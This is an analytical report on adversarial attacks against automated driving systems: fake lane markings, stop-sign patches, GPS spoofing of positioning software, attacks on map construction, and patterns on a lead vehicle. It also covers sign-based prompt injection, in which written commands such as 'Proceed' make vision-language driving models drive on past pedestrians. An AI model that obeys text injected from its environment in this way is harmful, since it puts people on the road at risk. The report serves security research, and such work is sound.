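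That figure compares one attack with others by their effect on the detector's output, so it does not show how often a car would leave its lane. The attacker also needs access to the training data and has to know which detector the developer will train on it, which is much harder than getting to a roadside. But an attacker who managed this could affect every car with the poisoned detector and trigger the error on a new road without calculating a new pattern.

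### Which lane detectors resist best

Lane detectors differ in how they turn an image into lines, and some designs resist attacks better than others. In *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper, Sato and Chen compared four designs by their effect on a car's path. They connected one detector of each design to OpenPilot's steering software and used the motion model to simulate 20 recorded highway drives, with attacks meant to steer the car left and right in each. They tested the Dirty Road Patch both with and without knowledge of the detector's internals, and a drawn line only without that knowledge.

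The table shows how often the car moved at least 0.735 metres in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds. The accuracy figures come from a standard test on ordinary images. The "No attack" column gives the share of drives in which the car strayed that far from the human driver's path.

| How the detector finds lines | Accuracy | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Black-box drawn line |
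|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation: decides for each pixel whether it belongs to a line | 96.5% | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| Row by row: picks one point per line in each row of the image | 95.9% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| Anchors: starts from straight lines and adjusts them sideways | 95.6% | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| Curve fitting: describes each line directly as a smooth curve | 88.6% | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

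The curve-fitting detector was the most resistant to every attack but the least accurate on ordinary images. Sato and Chen see a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. One possible reason is that a smooth curve can't follow every local detail, real or false. Earlier work they cite also found that this type of detector favours straight lines because most lines in its training images are straight. This bias would help a car stay in its lane on a straight highway.

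Some of the curve-fitting detector's resistance may only reflect a failure to find effective lines. When Sato and Chen counted a deviation in either direction as a success, lines designed for this detector misled it in 48% of scenarios, while lines designed for the anchor-based detector misled it in 90%. The search had therefore missed lines that worked. The OpenPilot results also support this explanation, since OpenPilot uses curve fitting and the Dirty Road Patch misled it in almost every scenario.

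Among the more accurate detectors, segmentation resisted drawn lines best. Sato and Chen suggest that the row-by-row detector relies too much on local details, whereas segmentation may use more information from the whole scene, such as lane lines usually running parallel. They note that Tesla used segmentation in the Model S and OpenPilot uses curve fitting, and believe that both companies chose these designs carefully.

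The comparison does not establish that, because it includes only one detector of each type and neither company's own network. The three more accurate detectors also failed in 20% to 30% of drives without any attack, so they were not steering as reliably as a commercial system should. Sato and Chen attribute such failures partly to errors in the motion model and to human drivers who did not keep to the middle of the lane. The results are a good reason to test a detector against drawn lines before choosing it, but they do not show that any design is safe from such lines.

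## If the lane detector is fooled, does the car leave its lane?

A fooled lane detector does not always make the car leave its lane, because the detector's output passes through several other programs before it reaches the steering. An attack has detector-level success if the detector gives a wrong output, and system-level success only if the car then goes somewhere it should not. Many studies report only how often the detector was wrong, which can greatly overstate the danger. In a Level 2 car, the driver may also correct an error that reaches the steering, and Tesla made this argument when it dismissed the sticker attack.

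### How later stages absorb an error

Tracking software combines the detections from successive camera frames. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where an object or line should appear next, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new detection:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (detection − prediction)

*K* lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the filter gives more weight to new data. Suppose *K* stays at 0.2 and a false line appears 1 metre to the left of the real one. After one frame, the estimate has moved only 0.2 metres, and it drifts back if the false line disappears. If the false line stays, the estimate moves 0.67 metres in five frames and 0.89 metres in ten, so the filter only delays the effect of a lasting error.

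Sato and colleagues note that many lane detectors, including OpenPilot's, use information from earlier frames to steady their output, since lane lines change little from one frame to the next.

Planning and control weaken a brief error further, because the planned path averages the two detected lines and the steering can change only gradually. But none of these steps checks whether the lane exists, so a false lane that stays in view long enough can still affect the steering.

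### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured the gap between detector errors and driving errors for stop signs. They tested three published attacks, which use printed patterns to hide a stop sign from an object detector, on four detectors in five combinations.

The researchers printed full-size signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them as an approaching car would see them, from 45 metres down to 4 metres away. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often the detector found the sign. They applied these rates in a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in one range, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the detections in that range. The simulated car had a tracker based on a Kalman filter, a planner from Baidu's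 Apollo driving system and the type of speed control used in OpenPilot.

Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the stop sign in 5% to 71% of frames. However, in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), they never made the car run a stop sign it would otherwise have obeyed.

The tracker explains most of this. With Apollo's settings, for instance, it starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If the detector misses 60% of frames at random, the chance that it misses any given six frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. At a miss rate of 98%, the chance is 89%.

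The attack also has to hide the sign until the car is too close to stop in time, which at 30 mph was about 15 metres from the stop line. One of the attacks left the sign visible in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered it before the car reached that point.

The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. The detector in that test could not detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and every frame taken from beyond that distance counted as a success for the attack. The same calculation, applied to the researchers' measurements for an unaltered sign, gives a miss rate of about 66%.

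### When the attacks did change the driving

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to account for the car's behaviour. The original methods gave every apparent size of the sign equal weight, but a sign looks small for most of a car's approach and grows quickly only at the end. The number of frames at each size *s* is therefore proportional to 1/*s*², and the researchers weighted the sizes accordingly. They also concentrated on the distances from where the sign is first detected to where the car must brake.

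| Detector | Frames missed, original attack | Frames missed, redesigned attack | Runs in which the car ran the sign, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% | 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53% | 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41% | 62% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The missing speeds are those at which the car did not reliably stop for an ordinary sign. The 10% result required a further adjustment to the pattern. Overall, the car ran the sign in about 70% of trials, up from zero, although the share of frames in which the detectors missed the sign rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. An attack's average success against the detector is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the car.

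The original attacks' zero success rate also depended on firm braking. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at *a* metres per second squared stops in a distance of *v*² / (2*a*). At 35 mph, that is about 20 metres with hard braking at 6 m/s², but 36 metres with gentle braking at 3.4 m/s². A car that brakes gently therefore has to recognize the sign from further away, where the attacks work better. With gentle braking, one of the original attacks succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with the settings of Autoware, another driving system.

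Without any redesign, an existing attack on pedestrian detection that uses a patterned T-shirt caused the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average.

The simulation may have made the tracker look more effective than it is. It deleted each detection independently, but real misses probably come in longer runs because consecutive frames look alike. Longer runs would make the tracker drop the sign more often. Wang and colleagues also had to recreate two of the attacks without the original code.

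### How far this carries over to lanes

The tracker's memory of earlier frames makes it harder to hide a stop sign but can help an attacker add a false lane. If the car detects the sign in even a handful of frames before the braking point, the hiding attack fails. Once the software has accepted a false lane, failing to detect it in a few frames may not matter.

Steering is also continuous, whereas stopping for a sign depends on one decision. A car that has drifted slightly can return to its lane once the real lines dominate again. This helps explain why, on marked roads, short drawn lines rarely worked and long ones worked much more often. The stop sign results therefore can't be used to predict how often a fake-lane attack will succeed, but they are a good reason to distrust results that count only detector errors.

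The usual scores for lane detectors have the same weakness. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) examines the standard accuracy score, which counts a detected point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the real line. The score gives distant points the same weight as near ones, and the lines of neighbouring lanes the same weight as those of the car's own lane. A car doesn't need to detect the far line of the next lane, but if it misses its own left line, it may follow the next line over instead and drift left.

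They proposed measuring the car's largest distance from the lane centre during a simulated drive:

deviation = max |*L*ₜ − *C*ₜ|

Here *L*ₜ is the car's sideways position at time *t* and *C*ₜ is the position of the lane centre. In normal driving, detectors with better standard accuracy scores tended to be worse at keeping the car in its lane, with a correlation of −0.55 or stronger. When the detectors were attacked, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship. A high accuracy score is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a car will stay in its lane when someone attacks its detector.

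The studies of lane-centering attacks described earlier provide better evidence of whether the car leaves its lane. The Dirty Road Patch studies measured the simulated car's path, and the 2021 sticker test and the shaped-sunlight test each moved a real vehicle out of its lane. These results show that a false lane can affect how a complete system steers, though there are too few tests with real vehicles to show how often this happens.

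### Tests on small robots

The stop sign result was one reason for a series of tests on moving hardware in March 2026. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports measurements on a Yahboom X3, a small wheeled robot that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network computed a target point on the road from the lower half of each camera image, and a simple controller steered towards it.

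The researchers ran each attack ten times. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with 5 seconds of normal driving and then 8 seconds under attack. In the fake-lane attack, a projector beside the track switched on after 5 seconds and cast false lane lines on the ground. The researchers measured how far the steering value differed from its average in runs without an attack.

| What the researchers changed | Average steering deviation |
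|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.018 |
| Projected false lane lines onto the track | 0.274 |
| Added adversarial noise to the camera image, calculated in one step | 0.272 |
| Added adversarial noise calculated in ten steps | 0.419 |
| Replaced the camera image with an artificial one | 0.342 |
| Overwrote the network's output before it reached the controller | 0.723 |
| Delayed camera frames | 0.067 |

The projected lines changed the steering about 15 times as much as normal variation did, without slowing the computer down. Overwriting the network's output, which resembles what an intruder with access to a car's computer could do, had the largest average effect. But that effect varied so much between runs that the researchers do not mark it as statistically significant.

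The values have no physical unit, and the researchers did not measure the robot's path or whether it left its lane. Their description of the robot's software includes no tracking stage that could have compensated for an error, and they tested no defences. Some figures are also hard to reconcile with the design, such as a 3.2% failure rate for an attack with ten runs. The tests confirm that a projected lane can influence a moving robot's steering, but they provide little evidence of how a car would respond.

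### Will the driver intervene?

In its reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla relied on the driver to override Autopilot. To prevent a crash that way, the driver must notice the error, decide to act and turn the wheel before the car reaches something dangerous.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for Tesla. Drivers in a simulator supervised a car in a bend while the researchers added a steering error without warning. The researchers compare this kind of failure to a system that loses a lane boundary and follows some other marking, which is what happens in a fake-lane attack. When drivers had nothing else to do, they always took over before the car reached the edge.

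Drivers reacted more slowly to gradual errors but still had more time left. If the car would have reached the edge in *T* seconds without intervention, the average time remaining at takeover was

time remaining ≈ 0.33 + 0.36 × *T*

When an error would have carried the car to the edge in 4.7 seconds, drivers took over after about 2.7 seconds, with 2 seconds to spare. For a swerve lasting 0.9 seconds, the formula gives a reaction time of a quarter of a second. That is implausibly fast for a surprised driver, so the formula can't be extended to attacks that quick.

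These drivers also had unusual advantages. Every 15-second trial contained a steering error, so they knew what to expect. The simulation treated the car as a single point, whereas a real car's wheels would cross the line sooner. When drivers also had to count certain letters they heard, they had about 0.1 seconds less to spare and turned the wheel about 12% less than in equally urgent situations without the task. Most of the variation in response times was between attempts by the same driver, so someone who usually reacts in time may still fail occasionally.

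### Drivers who did not expect a failure

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested a failure that drivers did not expect, based on road tests with a Volkswagen and a Tesla. In those road tests, the car drifted into the oncoming lane in tight bends because the system is only allowed to steer hard enough to produce a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². A car exceeds that limit above about 86 km/h in a bend with a radius of 190 metres.

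In a simulator, 32 drivers aged 24 to 46 travelled almost 9 kilometres on a country road while the Level 2 system worked normally. The car then drifted across the centre line towards an oncoming vehicle. The drivers had no other task, but none of the 31 who were using the system kept the car in its lane. They recognized the need to act only when the car was close to the line or about to cross it. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds from the crossing, partly because some had to put their hands back on the wheel first.

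Paula and colleagues cite another simulator study in which a gust of wind pushed the car sideways. Drivers supervising a Level 2 system took 1.27 seconds on average to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for those already steering by hand. The table compares reaction times like these with the time an attack needs.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Dirty Road Patch brings the car to the lane edge, recorded drives | About 0.9 s on average |
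| The same attack in a driving simulator | 0.97 s on a highway, 1.36 s on a local road |
| Driver steers after a gust, steering by hand | 0.69 s on average |
| Driver steers after a gust, supervising Level 2 | 1.27 s on average |
| Driver steers after the car crosses the line in a bend, supervising Level 2 | 1.18–1.74 s |
| Reaction time assumed in the patch studies | 2.5 s |

The patch studies' 2.5-second limit for a successful attack favours the attacker, because undistracted drivers in both simulator studies reacted faster than that. A driver might well stop an attack that takes 2 seconds, which the patch studies would count as a success. But the average patch attack reached the lane edge in less time than supervising drivers typically took to react.

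Drivers may still have time to avoid a collision after the car reaches the lane edge. In the experiment by Paula and colleagues, the oncoming vehicle was 2.75 seconds away when the car crossed the line, so drivers had between 1 and 1.6 seconds left once they began to steer. They would have had less time on a road with a barrier or a truck right beside the lane.

### Noticing the patch, and looking at the road

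A driver who recognizes a suspicious patch in advance has much more time to take over. But in the 100-person survey described earlier, from *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle* by Sato, Shen and colleagues, fewer than 20% said they would take over at least 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, even for the most visible pattern. Participants judged still images and had to decide about each one, so they were probably paying more attention to the road surface than most drivers do.

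Sato and colleagues divide their 2.5-second reaction time into 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 seconds to act. In their survey scenario, the patch began to affect the steering one second before the car reached the lane edge. A driver who needed 0.75 seconds to act would have had 0.25 seconds to notice that something was wrong.

Many drivers are not watching that closely. Research reviewed by Paula and colleagues shows that drivers pay less attention as they come to trust a Level 2 system, and take their hands off the wheel more often as they get used to it. Doing something else at the same time slowed reactions by up to 0.3 seconds. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* notes that when people steer manually, they guide their hands by where they look, and that automation interrupts this link. It cites an earlier experiment in which drivers were less stable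 after taking over from automatic steering.

Driver monitoring is meant to counter inattention. According to *PADA-AD Test*, Level 2 systems typically check whether drivers have their hands on the wheel, are watching the road, or both, and warn them if not. In the system that Paula and colleagues simulated, the first reminder came after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 400 metres in that time. Monitoring can make a driver more likely to be ready when an attack begins, but a reminder that takes 15 seconds to appear can't help during a one-second swerve.

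The car's own warnings may also come too late. In real-vehicle tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. Drivers typically need about 2.72 seconds to respond. A fake-lane attack could be even harder to catch, because nothing triggers a warning while the system detects that the car is following its lane.

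Tesla's argument is therefore reasonable when the car drifts slowly, the driver is attentive with hands on the wheel, and there is enough free space beside the lane. Switching off Autosteer also helps against fake lanes, because the car stops following them. The argument is much weaker when the car swerves suddenly next to oncoming traffic, even if the driver is attentive. It also does not fully answer the gamepad attack, because an intruder who controls the Autopilot computer may be able to keep sending steering commands after the driver switches Autosteer off.

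### Cars without a driver

The argument doesn't apply to a Level 4 car, because nobody has to supervise it. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* notes that drivers of such cars are still expected to respond if the system asks them to take over. But the system would first have to recognize that something was wrong, and a driverless taxi may have nobody on board who could respond. A Level 4 car therefore has to detect a false lane by itself, for example by comparing it with the detailed maps on which, according to Sato and colleagues, Level 4 systems rely heavily.

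## Are systems that do not depend on lane lines harder to mislead?

Systems that do not depend on lane lines are harder to mislead with false lines, but each relies on something else that an attacker can falsify. Researchers have misled all four designs in the table, mostly in simulation or on recorded data. Some attacks failed because a second source of information overrode the false one.

| Design | How the car decides where to drive | What the attacker falsifies |
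|---|---|---|
| Stored map | Works out its position on a detailed map made in advance | The satellite signals that help locate the car |
| Live map | Draws the road edges and lanes from its cameras as it drives | The view of a bend or fork |
| Image-to-driving network | Turns camera images into a path or driving commands with one neural network | The look of the road or of the vehicle ahead |
| Vision-language model | Interprets images and text together and chooses an action | A written sign |

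### Position on a stored map

A car with a stored map can locate the lanes regardless of what anyone has painted on the road, but only if it can determine its own position to within centimetres. In the Level 4 designs examined in *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020), the cameras and laser sensors detect only obstacles, and the positioning software alone determines whether the car is on the road. A large enough position error can therefore take the car off the road even if it detects every obstacle correctly.

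The positioning software combines data from three sources. A GPS receiver calculates a position from satellite signals, a LiDAR locator compares laser scans with scans stored in the map, and motion sensors track the car's movement between these updates. An attacker can spoof GPS by transmitting false signals that are stronger than the real ones. Engineers generally believed that combining the sources would defeat spoofing, because the LiDAR position would not match the false GPS one.

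Shen and colleagues tested this belief on the positioning software of Apollo, the system behind Baidu's robotaxis in China. The belief mostly held on a recorded drive. The researchers searched for the false GPS signals that would shift the estimated position furthest within a 10-second window. In 76% of windows, even the most effective signals could not shift it by the 0.895 metres needed to leave a local road. The software rejected GPS positions that jumped too far and corrected smaller errors using the five LiDAR updates it received between GPS updates.

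In 14% of the windows, however, the error grew exponentially to more than 2 metres. The reason lies in how the Kalman filter that combines the sources sets *K*, the weight of a new measurement. In the simplest case,

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the uncertainty of the current estimate and *R* that of the measurement. Suppose *R* is 0.09 for GPS. If *P* is 0.01, *K* is 0.1, and a GPS position that is wrong by 1 metre moves the estimate by 10 centimetres. If noisy sensors have raised *P* to 0.09, *K* is 0.5, and the same false position moves the estimate by half a metre. Once the estimate is far enough off, the correct LiDAR position looks like the error, and the filter discards it. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

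An attacker can't see when the filter is uncertain, so the researchers designed FusionRipper, an attack that first tests for uncertainty. The attacker follows the victim in another car and transmits a position with a small, constant error. If the victim drifts unusually far from the middle of its lane, the filter is probably uncertain, and the attacker then multiplies the error in each new signal. The victim moves in the opposite direction to the false shift, steering left if the software places it too far right.

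The researchers tried FusionRipper on six recorded drives, allowing up to two minutes for each attack. On every drive, it shifted the position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. On the Apollo recording, the two stages together would have taken the car off the road in 98% of attempts, compared with 14% for the constant error alone and 10% for the growing error alone.

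These success rates are for the best attack settings for each drive, which the researchers found by trying every combination. When they chose the settings in advance, after up to half a day of preparatory trials, the average rates were 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the opposite lane. They had no suitable map for five of the six drives, so they gave the software perfect LiDAR positions, which should have made the attack harder. No car actually left the road in these tests, and the results apply to Apollo's software as of 2020.

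### A map built while driving

Detailed maps are expensive to make and soon go out of date, so some companies use software that draws a map from the car's cameras during the drive. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) list Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto among these companies in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*. A lane detector typically works from one forward image, whereas this software combines views from all around the car and maps road edges and pedestrian crossings as well as lane lines.

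Lou and colleagues found that such software tends to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images. This works on a straight road but not at a fork or merge, where one side bends away and the other continues straight. The researchers selected 100 such asymmetric scenes from a public collection of recorded drives. Even without an attack, the widely used model MapTR drew about a third of them as symmetric, and VectorMapNet drew 60 as symmetric. The opposite error was rarer. Out of 100 symmetric scenes, MapTR drew 19 as asymmetric and VectorMapNet drew 7.

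The training images are one likely cause, since only about a fifth of them showed asymmetric scenes. The network also uses each road edge to help predict the others. If it can't detect where one edge starts to bend, it may copy the straight edge opposite.

An attacker can provoke this error from the roadside with a bright flashlight or a printed board that disturbs the view of the turn. In one attack, the researchers tried to make the turn disappear from the map, so that the car could not plan a route through it. In the other, they tried to make the turn appear to start too early, so that the planned path would cross the real edge of the road. They tested both attacks on MapTR, with a conventional route planner.

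| Result in 100 asymmetric scenes | No attack | Flashlight | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner could not reach at least one destination | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| At least one planned path crossed the real road edge | 10% | 27% | 21% |

The flashlight did not need very careful placement to cause unsafe paths. When the researchers picked the best of several random positions, without using their knowledge of the weakness, 22% of scenes had an unsafe path. Much of the increase from 10% to 27% may therefore come simply from shining a bright light at the cameras. The same test with the printed patch gave only 11%, so the patch's position and pattern mattered more.

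Adding LiDAR reduced the effect but did not remove it. With one model that combined LiDAR and cameras, destinations were unreachable in up to 27% of scenes under attack, although the figure for MapTR was 27% even without an attack.

The team also ran tests with a car in eight asymmetric scenes on closed roads in an industrial park. The flashlight made the turn disappear from the map in all eight, and the patch did so in seven. Without an attack, the turn was missing in one scene. Making the turn start too early was harder and worked in three scenes with the flashlight and two with the patch. At night, the flashlight could still hide a turn, but the patch was too dark to have any effect.

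In these road tests, the researchers collected images at a chosen point in each scene and checked the map that the software drew from them. The car did not steer by that map, so the tests do not show whether the errors would affect its driving. The disturbance also fades once the car has passed the light or board, which may give the software time to correct the map.

The weakness can cause errors even without an attacker. In one test, a passing vehicle briefly hid the start of the bend, and the software drew a straight road. Additional training on asymmetric scenes made MapTR more accurate but only partly reduced the attacks' effect on planning, which suggests that unbalanced training data is only part of the explanation.

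### A single network from images to driving

A developer can also train one neural network to turn camera images directly into a planned path or driving commands. Such a system has no separate lane detector to fool, but an attacker can design a pattern that changes the network's final output.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether this would also change how the car drives. They used three complete driving programs, or agents, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in a driving simulator. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, date from 2021 and 2022 and use cameras but no LiDAR. The researchers knew the networks' internals and placed printed patterns in the simulated scene, but did not alter the agents' software.

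A pattern on a straight road made all three agents stop. Making them steer wrongly was much harder. In the reported steering tests, on TCP and NEAT, the researchers tried to move the car into the oncoming lane on the straight road and to make it miss a right-hand bend. At first, every attempt failed. The patterns changed the path the network planned, but the steering did not follow it.

In TCP, a simple rule stopped the attack. The agent uses GPS to find the direction of the next point on its route. If the network's path deviates too far from that direction, the agent discards that path and steers towards the route point. When the researchers switched this rule off, the pattern made the car leave its lane. NEAT has a similar rule, but kept steering correctly even without it. The researchers think this was due to its controller, the conventional program that converts the planned path into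 steering commands. They calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

But TCP's rule checks only direction, so it did not prevent the unwanted stops, and a sudden stop can also be dangerous. The rule also depends on a correct GPS position, which Wong and colleagues assumed the attacker could not alter. An attacker who combined a pattern with GPS spoofing might get past the rule, but neither team tested this.

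The stopping attack would probably be harder on a real road. The researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the pattern because daylight bleached its colours, and they tested stopping at only one location.

### Diverting a car from the vehicle ahead

A pattern on the road affects a car only while the car approaches it. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, JackZebra, that shows the pattern on a screen at the back of a vehicle driving in front of the victim car, so the pattern stays in view. The attack is meant to lead the car to a destination the attacker chooses while the car continues to drive normally, so a passenger who doesn't know the city may not notice.

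The researchers calculated patterns for five steering directions in advance. During the drive, a rear-facing camera on the attacker's vehicle measures the victim's position, and software selects the pattern that should bring the victim closer to the attacker's route. For example, if the victim begins to turn left as planned, the screen shows a pattern that steers it right. At red lights and stop signs, the screen goes blank so the victim stops as usual.

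In the CARLA simulator, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against TCP and 34 of 39 against SimLingo, a newer agent built on a vision-language model. It succeeded less often on longer routes. Against SimLingo, it worked on 12 of 13 routes with one intersection and 10 of 13 with three. In a check of traffic violations, the diverted car ran no red lights but failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs.

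The researchers tested the attack on one route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and it failed to complete the route in three. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of these, and low sun reflected off it in the third. A filter that smooths suspicious areas of the camera image reduced successful diversions from 13 to 9 of 14 short routes, but in the four additional failures the car had already covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route.

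The attack's success on TCP is surprising because TCP had resisted every steering attempt by Wong and colleagues until they disabled its rule. The two teams used different trained versions of TCP, and JackZebra's screen stayed in view and responded to the car's movements. The main results also include no runs in which the vehicle ahead drove the same route with a blank screen, so it is unclear how much the pattern contributed and how much the victim was simply following another vehicle. Together, the two studies suggest that a rule blocking a fixed pattern may not block an attacker who can adapt, but they do not explain why.

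The physical test was much simpler than diverting a car through a city. Sun and colleagues ran TCP on a miniature car indoors and mounted a phone screen on a second miniature car ahead of it. The victim car's task was to drive straight. In the first room, the left-hand pattern made it steer 20.5° left on average and the right-hand pattern 13.1° right, compared with 1.4° right without a pattern. This confirms that a pattern on a real screen, seen through a real camera, can steer the agent.

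The attacker does not need an exact copy of the victim's network. Patterns designed for one version of TCP also worked on two others, which followed the attacker's route for at least 79% of its length in all eight tests.

### Signs that a vision-language model obeys

Some developers hope that vision-language models will help cars in situations that the training data did not cover. Such a model can use general knowledge to recognize that a scene is unusual and decide what to do. Its ability to read creates a new weakness, because it may treat the words on a sign as an instruction. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

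*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with written commands on DriveLM, a driving system in which a vision-language model answers questions about the camera images and then selects an action such as braking. In one scene, the car was waiting while pedestrians crossed. A sign with the word "Proceed" had no effect when printed in one pair of colours, but in another pair it made the model choose to drive on.

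The researchers automated the search for effective signs. They used a second language model to generate short phrases, then more phrases based on which ones had worked. A search program then tried the most promising phrases in different colours to find a sign that would work in many images of a scene, because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will record. This is a black-box attack, but it assumes that the attacker knows the developer's standing instructions to the target model.

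The table shows how often DriveLM chose the attacker's action with each of two underlying models. The researchers used one set of images to design the signs and kept another for testing.

| Underlying model | Test images, no sign | Test images, with sign | Design images, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

The signs had a large effect on GPT-4o and a modest one on InternVL, which chose the attacker's action in a third of the test images even without a sign. Burbano and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better, which would mean that a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

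The figures count the actions that the model selected, not crashes or traffic violations. The team also printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle, reporting success rates of at least 87%. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that this vehicle, while driving in a hallway, followed the words "Proceed Onward" even though its model had identified a possible collision with an obstacle. All the evidence for CHAI comes from simulation and miniature-vehicle tests, not full-size cars.

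People can easily read the sign, which makes it more conspicuous than a faint marking on the road. However, an attacker could show it on a display and remove the message as soon as the car has passed.

### What researchers have tested on commercial systems

None of these studies tested a robotaxi in service or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also drives on city streets under the driver's supervision. FusionRipper came closest, because Baidu used the same positioning software in its robotaxis, but Shen and colleagues ran it on recorded data. The sticker and projection tests described earlier used real Teslas, but with older Autopilot systems, so they can't show how FSD would respond.

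Research on newer designs has mostly been done in the laboratory. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models that control machines, lists the CHAI attack as tested in simulation and physical scenes, and several related attacks as tested in simulation and on real robots.

Lou and colleagues could not examine commercial mapping software because companies do not publish it. They expect it to have the same weakness, since most real roads are symmetric and planning software rarely checks the map it receives. The point about symmetry is plausible, but a company with a large fleet could collect data on far more forks and merges than the public dataset contains.

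Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, does not consider CHAI a threat to its products. It told Ismail that such an attack would matter only if a system "solely relied on a vision-language-action AI model" for sensing and control. Mobileye combines several models with fixed safety rules. One component proposes a plan, a second checks it, and a third provides an alternative if the check fails. The company also collects data from other cars, so its software can give less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored.

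An unnamed source at a self-driving company also told Ismail that no production car yet relies solely on a vision-language model. Rafay Baloch, founder of the security firm RedSec Labs, called the research "a wake-up call, not a crisis" and recommended that other sensors be able to override a command read from a sign.

The tests on TCP and NEAT support Mobileye's general argument that a separate check can stop an attack. They do not show that Mobileye's own checks would stop CHAI, and the company cited no test of CHAI on its system. Errors can also spread between cars. Lou and colleagues warn that if a deceived car uploads a false map to a shared database, it could mislead every car that uses the map.

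## Has either kind of attack happened on public roads?

The research, regulators' files and news reports discussed here contain no confirmed case of someone maliciously taking over a car's steering on a public road or marking a road to mislead a driver assistance system. Criminals do attack car networks, but they do it to steal the cars. Cars using driver assistance have entered oncoming lanes with no known attacker involved, so a real attack could easily be mistaken for an ordinary failure.

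In 2019, Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected." Tesla was replying to the gamepad experiment, but its wording applies to the whole report, including the stickers. The statement is evidence only of what Tesla had noticed in its own cars by then.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has an entry on the steering takeover and the fake lane, but the entry is a copy of Tencent Keen Security Lab's announcement, not a report of an attack on a driver. NHTSA confirmed none of the Jeep owners' reports of hacking, so owners' suspicions are not reliable evidence either.

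### What the absence of cases can prove

How much this absence proves depends on how likely investigators are to recognize an attack. If they recognize each one with probability *p*, the chance that they miss all of *n* attacks is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten attacks had taken place and investigators recognized half of all attacks, the chance of missing all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. If they recognized only 5%, the chance would be about 60%. Nobody knows the actual recognition rate, but it depends on what the car records and who examines the data.

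A Tesla may record detailed data about a crash. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about FSD, NHTSA asks for vehicle logs, crash recorder reports, video and recordings of the central display. For each crash, it also asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline should include the lane boundaries the system perceived, whether they were accurate and whether they conflicted with map data, along with the system's planned path and the driver's use of the wheel and pedals. NHTSA asks Tesla to base the timelines on whatever data is available, so some cars may not have stored all of this.

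Such a timeline could expose a fake-lane attack, because it would show a lane line that was missing from the map. The camera must also have captured the marking for the detector to respond to it. If the car saved the images, an investigator could check them for the marking.

A hijacked Autopilot computer would be harder to investigate. In the gamepad test, the false steering angle was part of an otherwise genuine message, so a log of messages alone might look normal. An investigator would have to notice that the steering did not match the planned path. An intruder with root access might also be able to alter or delete any logs stored on that computer.

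Official investigators can sometimes establish what happened inside a car. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden the driver assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is also investigating the crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

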